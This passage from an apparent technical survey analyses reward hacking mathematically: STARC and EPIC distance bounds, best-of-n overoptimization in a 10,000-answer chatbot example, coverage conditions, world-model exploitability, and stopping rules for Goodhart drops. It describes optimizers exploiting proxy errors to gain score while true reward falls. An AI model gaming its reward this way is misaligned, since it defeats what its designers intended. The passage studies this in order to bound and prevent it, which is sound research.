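The loss is much larger for the worst misordered pair. Settings −85° and 95° have the same proxy return, but their true returns are 0.087 and −0.087. Moving from −85° to a setting just short of 95° raises the proxy return very slightly and lowers the true return by almost 2 sin 5° = 0.174, about 8.7 percent of the range. Skalse and colleagues use the same construction to prove completeness.

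| Angle between the rewards | STARC distance (L2) | Loss at the proxy's optimum | Loss from the worst misordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1° | 0.017 | 0.008% | 1.7% |
| 5° | 0.087 | 0.19% | 8.7% |
| 20° | 0.35 | 3.0% | 34% |
| 45° | 0.77 | 15% | 71% |

The proxy in every row is hackable, although the worst loss varies by a factor of about 40.

Losing the full 8.7 percent requires crossing the whole disc while the proxy return hardly changes. Steadily increasing the proxy return is much safer here. If the machine starts at the proxy's worst setting, 185°, and turns the dial either way to 5°, its true return never falls more than 0.004 below an earlier value. Soundness applies to the first and last policies of a training run, so even after thousands of misordered steps the total loss is at most 8.7 percent, as long as the proxy return hasn't fallen overall.

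The tiny loss at the proxy's optimum depends on the disc being round. Suppose instead that a machine has two switches, and the true reward is 0.996 for turning on the first and 0.087 for turning on the second. The proxy has the same value for the first switch but a very slightly negative value for the second. The angle between the two rewards is again about 5 degrees. A machine that maximizes the proxy leaves the second switch off and loses 0.087 of true reward, which is 8 percent of the 1.083 range. No misordered pair in this example has a noticeably larger loss. A designer therefore can't count on full optimization being much safer than the worst case.

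### Completeness puts a number on hackability

On the disc, the worst loss as a share of the range is always between half the L2 STARC distance and the full distance, so the constants in the definitions of soundness and completeness are U = 1 and L = 1/2. The constants differ in other environments.

Completeness is nearly a quantitative version of the hackability result. The difference is that completeness allows the two policies to tie under the proxy, while a hackable pair requires the proxy return to rise. If they tie, mixing a little of the proxy's best policy into the policy that is worse under the true reward breaks the tie and barely changes the loss. If both policies already have the highest possible proxy return, mixing a little of the proxy's worst policy into the better one has the same effect. So when every policy is available and neither reward is trivial, any positive STARC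 distance implies a misordered pair with a loss of almost L times the distance, as a share of the range.

The open-set theorem also covers smaller sets of policies, such as those whose proxy return is nearly optimal. But the losses within such a set can be much smaller. On the disc with a 5-degree error, the largest loss from a misordered pair is 1.2 percent of the range among policies within 0.01 of the highest proxy return, compared with 8.7 percent without that restriction.

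### Definitions that ignore small losses

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* suggested, but did not develop, a relaxed standard called approximate unhackability. It counts a misordered pair of policies as evidence of hacking only if their true returns differ by more than a threshold ε. The later STARC theorems largely determine when a proxy meets this standard. If U times the distance times the range is at most ε, the proxy is approximately unhackable. If L times the distance times the range is more than ε, it is not, at least when every policy is available. If ε falls between these two values, the distance alone doesn't determine whether the proxy meets the standard. On the disc with a 5-degree error, the proxy is approximately unhackable for any ε of at least 0.174.

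Another graded measure, from *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), is "hacking capacity", the largest amount by which the proxy overestimates any policy in a given class.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a relaxed definition for cases where the reward function is correct but the model of the environment has errors. Two transition functions are ε-exploitable if one policy beats another by more than ε under the first function and loses to it by more than ε under the second. The 2022 suggestion, by contrast, depends only on the true loss.

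For the two rewards on the disc, the two-sided definition roughly halves the threshold that the proxy needs to pass, from 0.174 to 0.087, because the pair of policies with the largest true loss has almost no gap under the proxy. This is a weakness if the aim is to prevent harm, since an optimizer will choose a policy that scores slightly higher under the proxy even if it is far worse under the true reward. A two-sided threshold is also awkward for reward functions because it depends on their units. Multiplying the proxy by 100 makes its gaps 100 times as large without changing the policy ordering. Two models of the environment that share one reward function do not have this problem.

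The relaxed definition leads to a positive result, the safe horizon theorem. Let all rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let δ measure the error in the world model: for each state and action, add up the absolute differences between the two predicted probabilities of each next state, halve the sum, and take the largest result. The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of future steps that matter. The two models are ε-unexploitable on every set of policies whenever

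1/(1 − γ) ≤ H(ε, δ) = ½ · [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

For example, if the world model misplaces at most 1 percent of the probability (δ = 0.01) and the designer tolerates a gap of 1, then H = 11. Making the model 100 times as accurate raises H only to 101.

The proof resembles the one for soundness. For an effective horizon h, an existing result called the simulation lemma limits the difference between a policy's returns under the two models to

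B = h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ).

If two policies had gaps of more than ε in opposite directions, the gaps would add up to more than 2ε. Each policy contributes at most B to that sum, so B would have to exceed ε. Solving B = ε for h gives the safe horizon. The same limit on returns means that choosing a policy with the world model can lose at most 2ε of true return, even when the two policies have almost equal returns in the world model.

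The horizon can't be any longer in general. Suppose a system earns 1 per step until it slips into a state where it earns nothing forever. In reality, action 0 is safe and action 1 causes a slip 1 percent of the time, but the world model swaps the effects of the two actions. With an effective horizon of 11, always taking action 0 returns 11 in reality and 10 in the world model, while always taking action 1 returns 10 in reality and 11 in the world model. For each policy, the real and modeled returns differ by exactly 1, and any longer horizon would make the difference larger.

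In less contrived cases, the guarantee can be very loose. The paper compares the bound with actual gaps in a three-state environment with γ = 0.9, where the highest possible return is 10. It considers policies that choose the first action with the same probability in every state. In one case, the two models order all these policies identically, yet the theorem guarantees only that no gap exceeds 5.58. In two exploitable cases, the actual gaps are 0.66 and 4.35, while the bounds are 8.79 and 8.52.

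The theorem doesn't cover errors in the reward. If two rewards differ by at most δ, their returns differ by at most δ times the effective horizon, by the proof of soundness. With δ = 0.01 and a tolerated gap of 1, the horizon can be 100 instead of 11, because a mistaken reward affects only one step, while a mistaken transition can put the system in the wrong state for every later step.

### When one percent of the range is a catastrophe

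This helps a designer only if losing a small share of the range is acceptable. Suppose the true return runs from −1,000,000, a catastrophe, to 100, and doing nothing returns 0. One percent of the range is about 10,000, so a system that falls that far short of the best return gets about −9,900, far worse than doing nothing.

With this range, even the mild loss at the proxy's optimum on the disc is serious. An error of 5 degrees causes a loss of about 1,900, leaving a return of about −1,800. To guarantee that the system never goes from the best outcome to one worse than doing nothing, the designer would have to keep the loss under 0.01 percent of the range. On the disc, an angle of less than about 0.57 degrees between the rewards is enough to guarantee this. A designer who relied only on the STARC bound, which allows for every starting policy, would need an angle of less than 0.006 degrees.

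Dividing by the range removes the arbitrary scale of the reward. In the STARC paper, Skalse and colleagues also argue that a loss that looks tiny is still large if it is nearly all the return at stake. The range is mathematically convenient too, because it is zero only for a trivial reward and behaves like a length for canonicalised rewards. But the bottom of the range is the return of the worst possible policy, the one a system would find by working as hard as it could against its designers. Making that policy worse widens the range, so the same percentage permits a larger loss even if nothing else about the environment changes.

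*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) defines catastrophe using a threshold between two baselines, rather than the worst possible policy. The upper baseline is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen with no information about the environment or the true reward. The lower baseline is the best expected true reward from fully optimizing a reward function chosen with equally little information, plus a margin of half a standard deviation. An untrained humanoid robot that falls over and lies there, useless but harmless, illustrates the upper baseline. A superintelligent robot that maximizes a random reward function illustrates the lower one, because it might rearrange the world into something unrecognizable.

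Their example of a system in this position is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. If the agent does nothing, the utility company keeps the value of its current human-run operation. Random actions would probably cause only small hiccups, because even getting a code change accepted takes some competence. The value of doing nothing is therefore near the top of a range that extends very far down. The range is a much better yardstick for a task where even the worst policy does little damage.

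A designer could instead divide the loss by the gap between the best policy and doing nothing. This ratio is also unaffected by the scale of the reward. In the example, the gap is 100, so a loss of 1 percent of the range is 100 times what the system could have gained over doing nothing. However, no single constant makes a STARC distance sound under this measure for every true reward. Completeness implies that the worst loss at a given distance is at least a fixed share of the range, while the gap between the best policy and doing nothing can be an arbitrarily small share of it. The designer therefore needs to know the distance, the constant U, and where doing nothing falls within the range.

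Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of hacking avoids this problem by using the reference policy's true return as the threshold. If the reference policy is to do nothing, with a true return of 0, a fall in true return from 100 to 1 doesn't count as hacking, but a fall to −1 does.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom and others have argued that even a slight error in a reward function could be catastrophic. Skalse and colleagues noted in 2022 that nobody had rigorously established this. The open-set theorem doesn't establish it, because two misordered policies may differ very little in true reward. Soundness doesn't rule it out either, since it limits the loss only to a share of the range of true reward, and if that range is very wide, even a tiny share may be catastrophic.

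Designers can sometimes narrow the range of returns. If they disable the actions that lead to catastrophe, so that the remaining policies return between 0 and 100, then 1 percent of the range is a loss of 1. The angle argument behind the STARC bound still works for a smaller convex set of visit counts, although its constant will be worse if that set is long and thin. Only adding a penalty for catastrophic policies to the proxy does not narrow the range, because those policies remain available.

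## Small average error can hide the errors that optimization finds

On the two-dimensional disc, the true reward could never fall by more than 8.7 percent of its range when the two rewards were 5 degrees apart. When a chatbot chooses among thousands of answers, an angle of about 2 degrees can be enough for the true reward to fall by its whole range. The distance averages the proxy's error over many answers, so it can be small even when the proxy badly overrates one answer, and optimization can select that answer.

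Suppose a chatbot can give 10,000 answers to a question, and the reference policy gives each equally often. Half have a true reward of 1 and half have a true reward of 0. The proxy reward equals the true reward for every answer except one, which has a true reward of 0 but a proxy reward of 2.

The proxy is excellent by the usual average measures. Its mean squared error is 2²/10,000 = 0.0004, its correlation with the true reward is about 0.9992, and the Pearson distance that EPIC uses is about 0.02 out of a possible 1. It ranks a random good answer above a random worthless one 99.98 percent of the time. But the answer with the highest proxy reward is worthless, so a chatbot that fully maximizes the proxy gets the minimum true reward instead of the maximum.

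With best-of-n selection, the chatbot gives a good answer unless the overrated answer is among the n samples or all the samples are worthless. The expected true reward is therefore 0.9999ⁿ − 0.4999ⁿ.

| Samples per question | Chance of returning the overrated answer | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.00 | 0.998 |
| 100 | 1% | 1.01 | 0.990 |
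| 1,000 | 9.5% | 1.10 | 0.905 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.63 | 0.37 |

True reward peaks at 13 samples and falls below the reference policy's 0.50 at about 6,900 samples. An engineer who tried up to 100 samples would see almost no harm.

The chi-squared inequality allows for the worst case here. A policy that always gives the overrated answer has a chi-squared divergence of 9,999 from the reference policy. At that divergence, the inequality limits the average error to 2, which is exactly the error this policy has.

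### Why the STARC bound still holds

With L2 norms, the STARC distance between the two rewards is 0.04 out of a possible 2. The STARC theorem limits the loss to this distance times a constant that depends on the number of answers, N. Finding the constant starts with d, the distance between the two canonical rewards after each is scaled to length 1.

1. Suppose the chatbot switches from answer a to answer b, and the proxy rates b at least as highly as a. The scaled true reward can then fall by no more than the difference between the two scaled rewards changes from a to b.
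2. That change is the dot product of the difference with a list that has 1 at a, −1 at b and 0 elsewhere. This list has length √2, so the change is at most √2 · d.
3. Multiplying by the length of the canonical true reward restores the original units. For a given range, the length is greatest when half the answers have the highest reward and half the lowest, and it is then √N/2 times the range.

Hence

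loss as a share of the range ≤ √2 · d · √N/2 = d√(N/2).

The same limit applies if the chatbot chooses its answers at random, because the difference between two probability distributions also has length at most √2.

With 10,000 answers, the theorem limits the loss to about 71 times the distance. This limit reaches 100 percent of the range, the largest possible loss, when d is √(2/N), or 0.014. At the actual distance of 0.04, the limit is 283 percent, so the theorem does not exclude the loss of 100 percent.

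A better proof could not improve this constant much. Suppose another proxy overrates one worthless answer by 0.5 and underrates one good answer by 0.5. Its distance from the true reward is only 0.0141, but it gives the two answers the same score. Switching from the good answer to the worthless one therefore leaves the proxy reward unchanged, while the true reward falls by its whole range.

In their general proof, Skalse and colleagues get the constant from the fact that any two norms on a finite-dimensional space differ by at most a constant factor. The √N in the example comes from this factor.

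### Average or largest error

The STARC family also includes distances based on the largest error. Skalse and colleagues prove that the range of returns is a norm on canonical rewards, so one can scale each reward to a range of 1 instead of a length of 1. The distance can then be the largest difference between the two scaled rewards on any answer, after shifting one of them by the constant that makes this difference smallest.

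Scaling the proxy to a range of 1 halves its scores, so good answers get 0.5, the overrated answer gets 1, and the other worthless answers get 0. Subtracting these from the true rewards leaves 0.5, −1 and 0. The best shift brings the extremes to 0.75 and −0.75, so the distance is 0.75 out of a possible 1. In a one-step problem like this, the loss as a share of the range is at most twice the distance, however many answers there are.

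The table shows what happens when the number of answers changes but the proxy still overrates one worthless answer in the same way.

| Number of answers | Mean squared error | L2 distance | L2 distance at which the bound becomes useless | Largest-error distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.75 |
| 10,000 | 0.0004 | 0.04 | 0.014 | 0.75 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000004 | 0.004 | 0.0014 | 0.75 |

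In every row, maximizing the proxy loses all the attainable true reward. The L2 distance falls towards zero as the number of answers grows, while the largest-error distance stays at 0.75. Both are STARC distances, so in theory they agree up to constant factors, but with a million answers the largest-error distance is nearly 190 times the L2 distance.

A designer who fears a powerful optimizer should therefore measure distance by the largest error, but this measure can track regret poorly. In the random environments that Skalse and colleagues tested, L1, which adds up absolute differences, was the best unweighted norm for the VAL canonicalisation. The combination that reduced EPIC's correlation with regret to 0.052 used largest-error norms for both steps. The likely reason is that the differences between random rewards are spread over many transitions, so the largest one is a poor guide to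 the typical loss.

The largest error is also hard to measure. A random sample of 1,000 answers has a 90 percent chance of missing the overrated one, and if it does, both distances computed from the sample are exactly 0. An engineer would need about 30,000 random answers for a 95 percent chance of including it. Searching for suspiciously high scores would immediately find the answer the proxy scores highest, but that search is itself a way of optimizing the proxy.

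A clean sample still gives some assurance, but only for selection from far fewer answers than the sample contained. If 1,000 random answers contain no errors, the engineer can be 95 percent confident that the proxy misjudges at most 0.3 percent of answers. At that rate, the candidates in best-of-10 selection would include a misjudged answer at most 3 percent of the time, but those in best-of-1,000 could include one up to 95 percent of the time.

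### The part of the score distribution that best-of-n uses

In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion without assuming that most scores are exact. They rank answers by proxy score and consider the average true reward at each rank. Best-of-64 returns an answer from the top 1 percent of scores about half the time. More generally, the outcome of best-of-n depends mainly on the top 1/n of the ranking.

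Gui and colleagues prove that if two proxies give the same average true reward at every rank below the top share δ, then their expected true rewards under best-of-n differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ, as a share of the true reward's range. The 10,000-answer example attains this bound. If the top-scoring answer had been good instead of worthless, the expected true reward would have been 0.001 higher with 10 samples and 0.63 higher with 10,000. An engineer could hardly tell from the results which of the two proxies they had until n approached 10,000. Gui and colleagues conclude that nobody should extrapolate a rising curve beyond the number of answers tested.

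*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) shows that the problem doesn't require a freak error. Best-of-n succeeds when the highest-scoring correct answer outscores the highest-scoring incorrect one. Going from one sample to two helps exactly when the reward model scores a random correct answer above a random incorrect one more than half the time. With many samples, success depends only on the upper tails of the score distributions for correct and incorrect answers.

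Suppose both distributions are bell curves, and correct answers have a higher average score but incorrect answers have a more variable one. The incorrect answers eventually win. They catch up at roughly

n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)],

where μ_c and μ_w are the average scores of correct and incorrect answers, and σ_c and σ_w are the standard deviations.

For example, suppose a reward model's scores average 1 for correct answers, with a standard deviation of 1, and average 0 for incorrect answers. If the standard deviation for incorrect answers is 1.25, the reward model ranks 73 percent of pairs correctly, and n* is about 3,000. If it is 1.1, the reward model ranks 75 percent correctly, and n* is about 5 × 10²¹, which is too large to reach in practice. Only the first case poses a practical danger, yet the two differ by only two percentage points on an ordinary accuracy test.

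Evidence so far on how often real reward models fail in this way is fairly reassuring. Gui and colleagues examined public data with 32 answers to each prompt, covering five tasks and several reward models. Failures in the top ranks were rare, and all occurred in code generation. Their measure of true reward in the top ranks predicted where limiting n would help only about as well as ordinary ranking accuracy did, so the average measure was not hiding much in these data. With 32 answers per prompt, though, the data could not reveal an error that affects one answer in 10,000.

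They also generated 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems and had reward models score them. When the reward models were given both the question and the answer, selecting from more answers never clearly reduced accuracy. When one model, Tulu, was given only the answer, accuracy peaked when selecting from 4 answers and was 6 percentage points lower with 256. The answers it scored in the top 1 percent had gone from better than average to worse than average. The candidate answers were the same in both tests, so the difference came entirely from how the reward model scored them.

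### How much a small average error can guarantee

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) analyze best-of-n when the reward model has a small mean squared error, ε², on the reference policy's answers. Their bound on the regret of best-of-n has two parts. One shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, because more samples are more likely to include a good answer. The other grows in proportion to √(n · ε²).

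The growing part of the bound comes from errors just common enough to appear in n samples. If the proxy errs only on a 1/n share of answers, each error can be as large as √(n · ε²) without pushing the mean squared error above ε². For large n, the samples include at least one such answer about 63 percent of the time. With ε² = 0.0004 and 100 samples, a proxy could overrate 1 percent of answers by 0.2. The proxy in the 10,000-answer example does less damage at 100 samples because it errs on only one answer, which 100 samples seldom include. Huang and colleagues prove that, apart from constants and logarithmic factors, nobody can improve the growing part without knowing more about the errors.

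How well any method can do also depends on coverage, which is how well the reference policy's answers represent a good policy's answers. Huang and colleagues measure a policy's coverage by dividing each answer's probability under that policy by its probability under the reference policy, then averaging this ratio over the policy's own answers. The average, C, equals 1 plus the chi-squared divergence, and a lower C means better coverage. In the example, C is 2 for a policy that gives every good answer equally often and 10,000 for one that always gives the overrated answer.

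No method can guarantee a regret much below √(C · ε²) against a good policy, and best-of-n generally can't guarantee even that. With the best n, its guaranteed regret is proportional to ε^(2/3) instead of ε, ignoring logarithms. If ε is 0.02, ε^(2/3) is about 0.074. Best-of-n does better when the good policy never makes any single answer much more probable than the reference policy does. The example meets this condition, which helps explain why 13 samples work so well there.

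Huang and colleagues propose a method that reaches the limit up to constant factors. It samples answers, sets a cutoff score λ, and returns each answer with a probability proportional to

π₀ · max(score − λ, 0) / β,

where π₀ is the answer's probability under the reference policy. The cutoff makes these probabilities add up to 1, and a larger β makes the method more cautious. This is the policy that maximizes the proxy reward minus β times half the chi-squared divergence.

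In the example, with β = 0.5, the cutoff is almost 0. The overrated answer scores twice as high as a good one, so it is twice as likely as any single good answer. There are 5,000 good answers, so the chatbot gives the overrated one only 4 times in 10,000, and the true reward is 0.9996. Drawing more samples doesn't change this. Best-of-n, by contrast, always returns the highest-scoring sample, even if its score is only slightly higher than the others.

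The designer still has to choose β. With β = 0.001, the chatbot gives the overrated answer 10 percent of the time, and with β = 0.0001 it gives that answer almost every time. The recommended value depends on ε and C, which the designer may not know. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), which proposes another pessimistic version of best-of-n, notes that the guarantee also assumes a small squared error on the reference policy's answers. When Huang and colleagues tested their method on school mathematics problems, its accuracy stayed nearly level as the number of samples grew, while best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell.

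### Covering good behaviour or all behaviour

Research on learning from fixed data uses a stricter measure, the concentrability coefficient. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) defines it as the largest ratio, across all states, actions and time steps, of the optimal policy's visit counts to those of the policy that produced the data. If the ratio is finite, an algorithm can find a nearly optimal policy given enough data, but if it is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee an improvement on the policy that produced the data.

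This condition concerns only a good policy, but some training methods need the data to cover every policy they might produce, including bad ones. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) puts Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) in this group. DPO trains a chatbot on people's choices between pairs of answers without first fitting a separate reward model. Under the paper's standard, showing that a method avoids overoptimization means proving a guarantee that requires the data to cover only one good policy.

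In the 10,000-answer example, covering a good policy gives a ratio of 2, because good answers make up half the data, while covering every policy gives a ratio of 10,000, because one possible policy always gives the overrated answer. A cautious method can rely on the weaker requirement, covering a good policy, because it avoids answers it has little evidence about. The paper proposes such a method and proves a guarantee for it, but in one version of the guarantee the data needed still grows with the square of the number of possible answers, which is far too much for free text.

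KL divergence increases only slightly with such a loss of coverage, because it is at most ln(1 + χ²). *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) uses this bound. For a chatbot that always gives the overrated answer, the KL divergence equals the bound, which is only 9.2 nats.

### Choosing the coverage distribution

In the example, the best policy under the proxy always gives an answer that makes up one ten-thousandth of the coverage data, so the constant K in EPIC's bound is 10,000. The bound is then about 1,600 times the largest possible loss, even though the EPIC distance is only 0.02.

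Someone who doesn't know which transitions an optimizer will reach could weight them all equally. Gleave and colleagues note that K is then at most the number of actions times the square of the number of states. This limit is 4,096 for the environments with 32 states and 4 actions, but it is far larger for text. A vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ answers that are 100 fragments long. If all of them count equally, the L2 STARC bound is useless unless the distance is below about 10⁻²³⁵. Nearly all of these answers are also gibberish, so testing the proxy on a random sample of them would reveal almost nothing about its accuracy on sensible ones.

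Weighting answers by how often the reference policy gives them avoids wasting effort on gibberish, but it also gives almost no weight to the rare answers that an optimizer may favour. Gleave and colleagues point out that any method that just observes a reward model's outputs can predict the model's behaviour only on transitions that came up in testing. Training a policy on the reward model and watching the result has the same limitation.

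Coverage also affects how EPIC removes potential shaping, because that step subtracts averages over states and actions. Gleave and colleagues prove that changing the reward for one transition changes this correction most when the transition's action and next state are common in the distributions used for averaging. With 100 states and 4 actions, all equally likely, an error of 1 on one transition changes the correction by only about 0.0025. If the averages concentrate on a few states and actions, one wrong reward among them can distort the canonical reward for every transition.

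For ordinary learned rewards, the choice of distribution seems to matter less than these extremes suggest. In the maze experiments, the EPIC distances of the four learned rewards varied by less than a factor of two across data from a random policy, an expert and a mixture of both, and their ranking stayed the same. Gleave and colleagues also tried deliberately bad distributions, including one full of physically impossible moves and one confined to a small area without the goal. Only one of these distributions changed the ranking. The exception to this stability was the Mirage reward, which had a large error in a place that the data rarely covered. These results support using EPIC to compare reward models from ordinary training, but only weakly support using it to rule out a rare, large error.

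### When the environment changes

An error that is rare in training can become common if the effects of actions change. Suppose a machine has two buttons. Button A usually produces a good result, worth 1 under both rewards, but one time in 10,000 it produces a fault, which has a true reward of 0 and a proxy reward of 2. Button B does nothing, which is worth 0 under both. An update then rewires button B so that it always produces the fault. The figures below are again direct calculations.

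| Distance | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| STARC, L2 norms | 0 | 2 |
| EPIC, data from pressing both buttons equally often | 0.014 | 1 |
| EPIC, all three outcomes weighted equally | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The STARC distance goes from its minimum to its maximum, even though neither reward function changes. Both values are correct, because both rewards favour button A before the update and the proxy favours button B afterwards. But the initial distance of 0 could not be used to predict what would happen after the update.

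EPIC's formula doesn't use transition probabilities, but the data used to compute the distance may still depend on them. If the data come from pressing the buttons before the update, the fault almost never appears and the distance is close to 0. If the three outcomes are weighted equally, the distance is 0.71 in both environments. The designer would then have had a warning in advance, but also a reason to doubt a proxy that was harmless in the original machine.

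Skalse and colleagues don't see having to recompute STARC for a new environment as a meaningful limitation. They also describe related distances that ignore transition probabilities but have weaker guarantees. Recomputing works if the designer has the new environment or a good simulation of it. A designer who has neither must choose which currently rare outcomes to include in the comparison and how much weight to give them.

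## What happens to true reward as optimization grows stronger

A regret bound compares the starting policy with the final one but doesn't cover the policies in between. Engineers watching a training run can see how the proxy scores those policies, and they want to know when to stop. Karwowski and colleagues use the polytope of visit counts to explain why true return tends to rise at first, why it sometimes falls later, and how an engineer could stop training before it falls.

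### Why true return can rise and then fall

Their account assumes that training follows steepest ascent, moving the visit counts at every point in the direction that raises proxy return fastest for the distance travelled. They expect most training methods to follow roughly this path. A path that starts inside the polytope runs straight in the proxy's direction until it meets a face. If the angle between the two rewards is below 90 degrees, true return also rises along this stretch. At the face, the path has to turn and follow the face in whichever direction still raises proxy return fastest, which may lower true return.

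Suppose a machine has two switches, and a policy sets the probability of turning each one on. The true reward is 1 for turning on the left switch and 0.4 for the right one. The proxy gives 1 for the left switch and −0.2 for the right one, so the two rewards are 33 degrees apart. The policy starts by turning each switch on half the time. A direct calculation gives the following path.

| Point on the path | Left switch on | Right switch on | Proxy return | True return |
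|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Path meets a face | 100% | 40% | 0.92 | 1.16 |
| Proxy's maximum | 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Until the left switch is always on, the true return gained from it outweighs the small loss from the right switch. After that, the machine can raise its proxy return only by turning the right switch off, which lowers its true return. The Goodhart drop is 0.16, or 11 percent of the range of true return.

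True return falls whenever the direction of travel is more than 90 degrees from the true reward. Let α be the angle between the direction of travel and the proxy, and θ the angle between the two rewards. The angle between the direction of travel and the true reward is at most α + θ, so true return can fall only if α + θ is more than 90 degrees. In the example, α is 0 at first and 79 degrees after the turn. If the true reward had been less than 11 degrees from the proxy, true return would have kept rising to the end.

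A drop in true return is less likely when the angle between the rewards is smaller, because the path can turn further before α + θ reaches 90 degrees. More optimization pressure makes a drop more likely because it takes the path around more corners, and Karwowski and colleagues prove that α never decreases along the way. If α did decrease, a later stretch of the path would raise proxy return faster than an earlier one. A straight line from the start of the earlier stretch to the end of the later one would then be steeper than the earlier stretch. Steepest ascent would have taken that line, which lies inside the polytope because the polytope is convex.

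Their own worked example has two states, two actions and a discount factor of 0.9. It uses these rewards:

| Reward function | State 0, action 0 | State 0, action 1 | State 1, action 0 | State 1, action 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.170 | 0.228 | 0.538 | 0.064 |
| Nearer proxy | 0.248 | 0.196 | 0.467 | 0.089 |
| Farther proxy | 0.325 | 0.165 | 0.396 | 0.114 |

The nearer proxy is halfway between the true reward and the farther proxy. (The paper's text swaps the two angles, but its reward tables make the order clear.) Training starts from a policy that acts at random, and optimization pressure then increases. Both proxies wrongly give action 0 the higher immediate reward in state 0, but only the farther one produces a Goodhart drop. When training on that proxy, the policy's path meets an edge of the polytope and turns towards a different corner from the one that maximizes the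 true reward.

### How often the drop occurs

Karwowski and colleagues measured the drop in small simulated environments. Some were grids with up to 14 cells on a side, including grids with a cliff that the system could slip off. Others had random transition probabilities and up to 512 states, or were shaped like branching trees. In each environment, they drew two random reward functions and used one as the true reward. They mixed in increasing amounts of the other to make ten proxies at increasing distances from the true reward, then optimized each proxy at 27 levels of pressure.

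The normalized drop height is the size of a Goodhart drop as a share of the range of true return. In the switch example, it is 0.11.

They collected 30,400 data points and found that true return dropped in 19.3 percent of them. In the other 80.7 percent, the fully optimized policy was at least as good as any policy from weaker optimization. Some of those proxies may still have been poor, because true return can rise throughout optimization and still end well below the best possible.

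The 19.3 percent includes drops of any size, and most were small. In further tests on random environments, the average drop was about 3 percent of the range or less, counting cases without a drop as zero. Larger angles tended to come with larger drops, as the geometry predicts, but the angle accounted for only about 8 percent of the variation. This is unsurprising, since a drop also depends on where the faces of the polytope lie. True return also tended to peak later for closer proxies. The number of states had no detectable effect. Karwowski and colleagues take this as a reason to expect drops in larger environments too, but that is a long extrapolation from a few hundred states.

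The frequency also depends on how the researchers generated the rewards. They mixed in random numbers, which is not how engineers choose proxies, so 19.3 percent is not an estimate of the chance that a real proxy will fail.

### Stopping before the drop

An engineer who knows an upper limit on θ can stop as soon as α + θ exceeds 90 degrees. This doesn't require knowing the true reward, because α depends only on the proxy and the path. Let ℓ be the length of the proxy reward after projection onto the directions in which visit counts can vary. The rule is to stop before the first step for which

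(gain in proxy return) / (distance between the visit counts) < ℓ · sin θ.

In the switch example, ℓ is 1.02 and the threshold is 0.56. Proxy return rises by 1.02 per unit of distance before the turn and by 0.20 after it. The rule therefore stops the machine at the turn, where true return peaks at 1.16.

Karwowski and colleagues prove that a step can lower true return for some reward within θ of the proxy exactly when the step's gain per unit of distance falls below this threshold. They also prove that, if this ratio never increases along the path, the stopping point has the best worst-case true return of any point on the path. In their experiments, the stopping rule prevented every drop in true return.

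The guarantee depends on the angle θ that the engineer assumes. If the real angle is larger, the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule. Overestimating the angle is safe but makes training stop earlier than necessary.

Even with the right angle, the rule can give up a lot of true return, because it stops when the return might fall under some reward within θ of the proxy. Suppose the true reward for the right switch had been −0.8 instead of 0.4. The true reward would then be closer to the proxy, at 27 degrees, and full optimization would have given the best possible return of 1. An engineer who knew only that the angle was at most 33 degrees would still stop at the turn, with a return of 0.68.

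The table shows how much true reward the rule lost in the experiments that used a bonus for random behaviour to control optimization pressure.

| Environment | Average loss | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 44% | 44% |
| Grid with a safe path | 41% | 36% |
| Plain grid | 29% | 21% |
| Tree | 20% | 10% |
| Random transitions | 10% | 0.1% |

In every kind of environment, at least one run lost practically all the reward at stake. In some other runs, stopping early increased the true reward.

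These losses support the objection that the rule will often stop training too soon to be useful. A path meets a face when the probability of some action in some state reaches zero. If training starts from random behaviour in a large environment, this can happen while the policy still acts at random almost everywhere, so a system that has to stop there has learned very little. A small θ helps, because it rules out true rewards that differ sharply from the proxy and lets the path go around more corners. The median loss was only 0.1 percent in random environments, but losses in the grids could be very large.

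A more basic objection is that the engineer may be unable to know θ. In the best-known stories about Goodhart's law, the proxy works well in ordinary conditions and fails completely elsewhere. A bounty on dead snakes rewards useful hunting until people start to breed snakes. The angle θ between the bounty and its purpose was large all along, because it depends on the reward for breeding even before anyone tries it. But an official who had seen only hunting would have guessed a small angle, and the guarantee would not have applied.

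The rule is therefore most useful when someone can keep checking the true reward during training. Karwowski and colleagues outline a procedure in which the engineer gets a better estimate of the true reward whenever the path reaches the threshold. The better estimate reduces θ, and training continues. If the estimates can be made arbitrarily accurate, the procedure ends at the best policy under the true reward.

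It is also unclear how well the geometry describes language model training, which adjusts a neural network's weights using noisy samples. The path this takes through visit counts may be far from steepest ascent. The theorem on which steps are safe applies to any pair of policies, but the explanation of why drops in true reward become more likely as optimization pressure increases depends on the shape of the path.

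### Proxies that leave something out

Designers often leave things they care about out of a reward function because those things are hard to measure. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which optimizing a reward function with any such omission eventually does unlimited harm.

In one model, a state of the world consists of several attributes, and people prefer more of each. Limited resources prevent all the attributes from being high at once. The proxy depends on only some of the attributes, and the system keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

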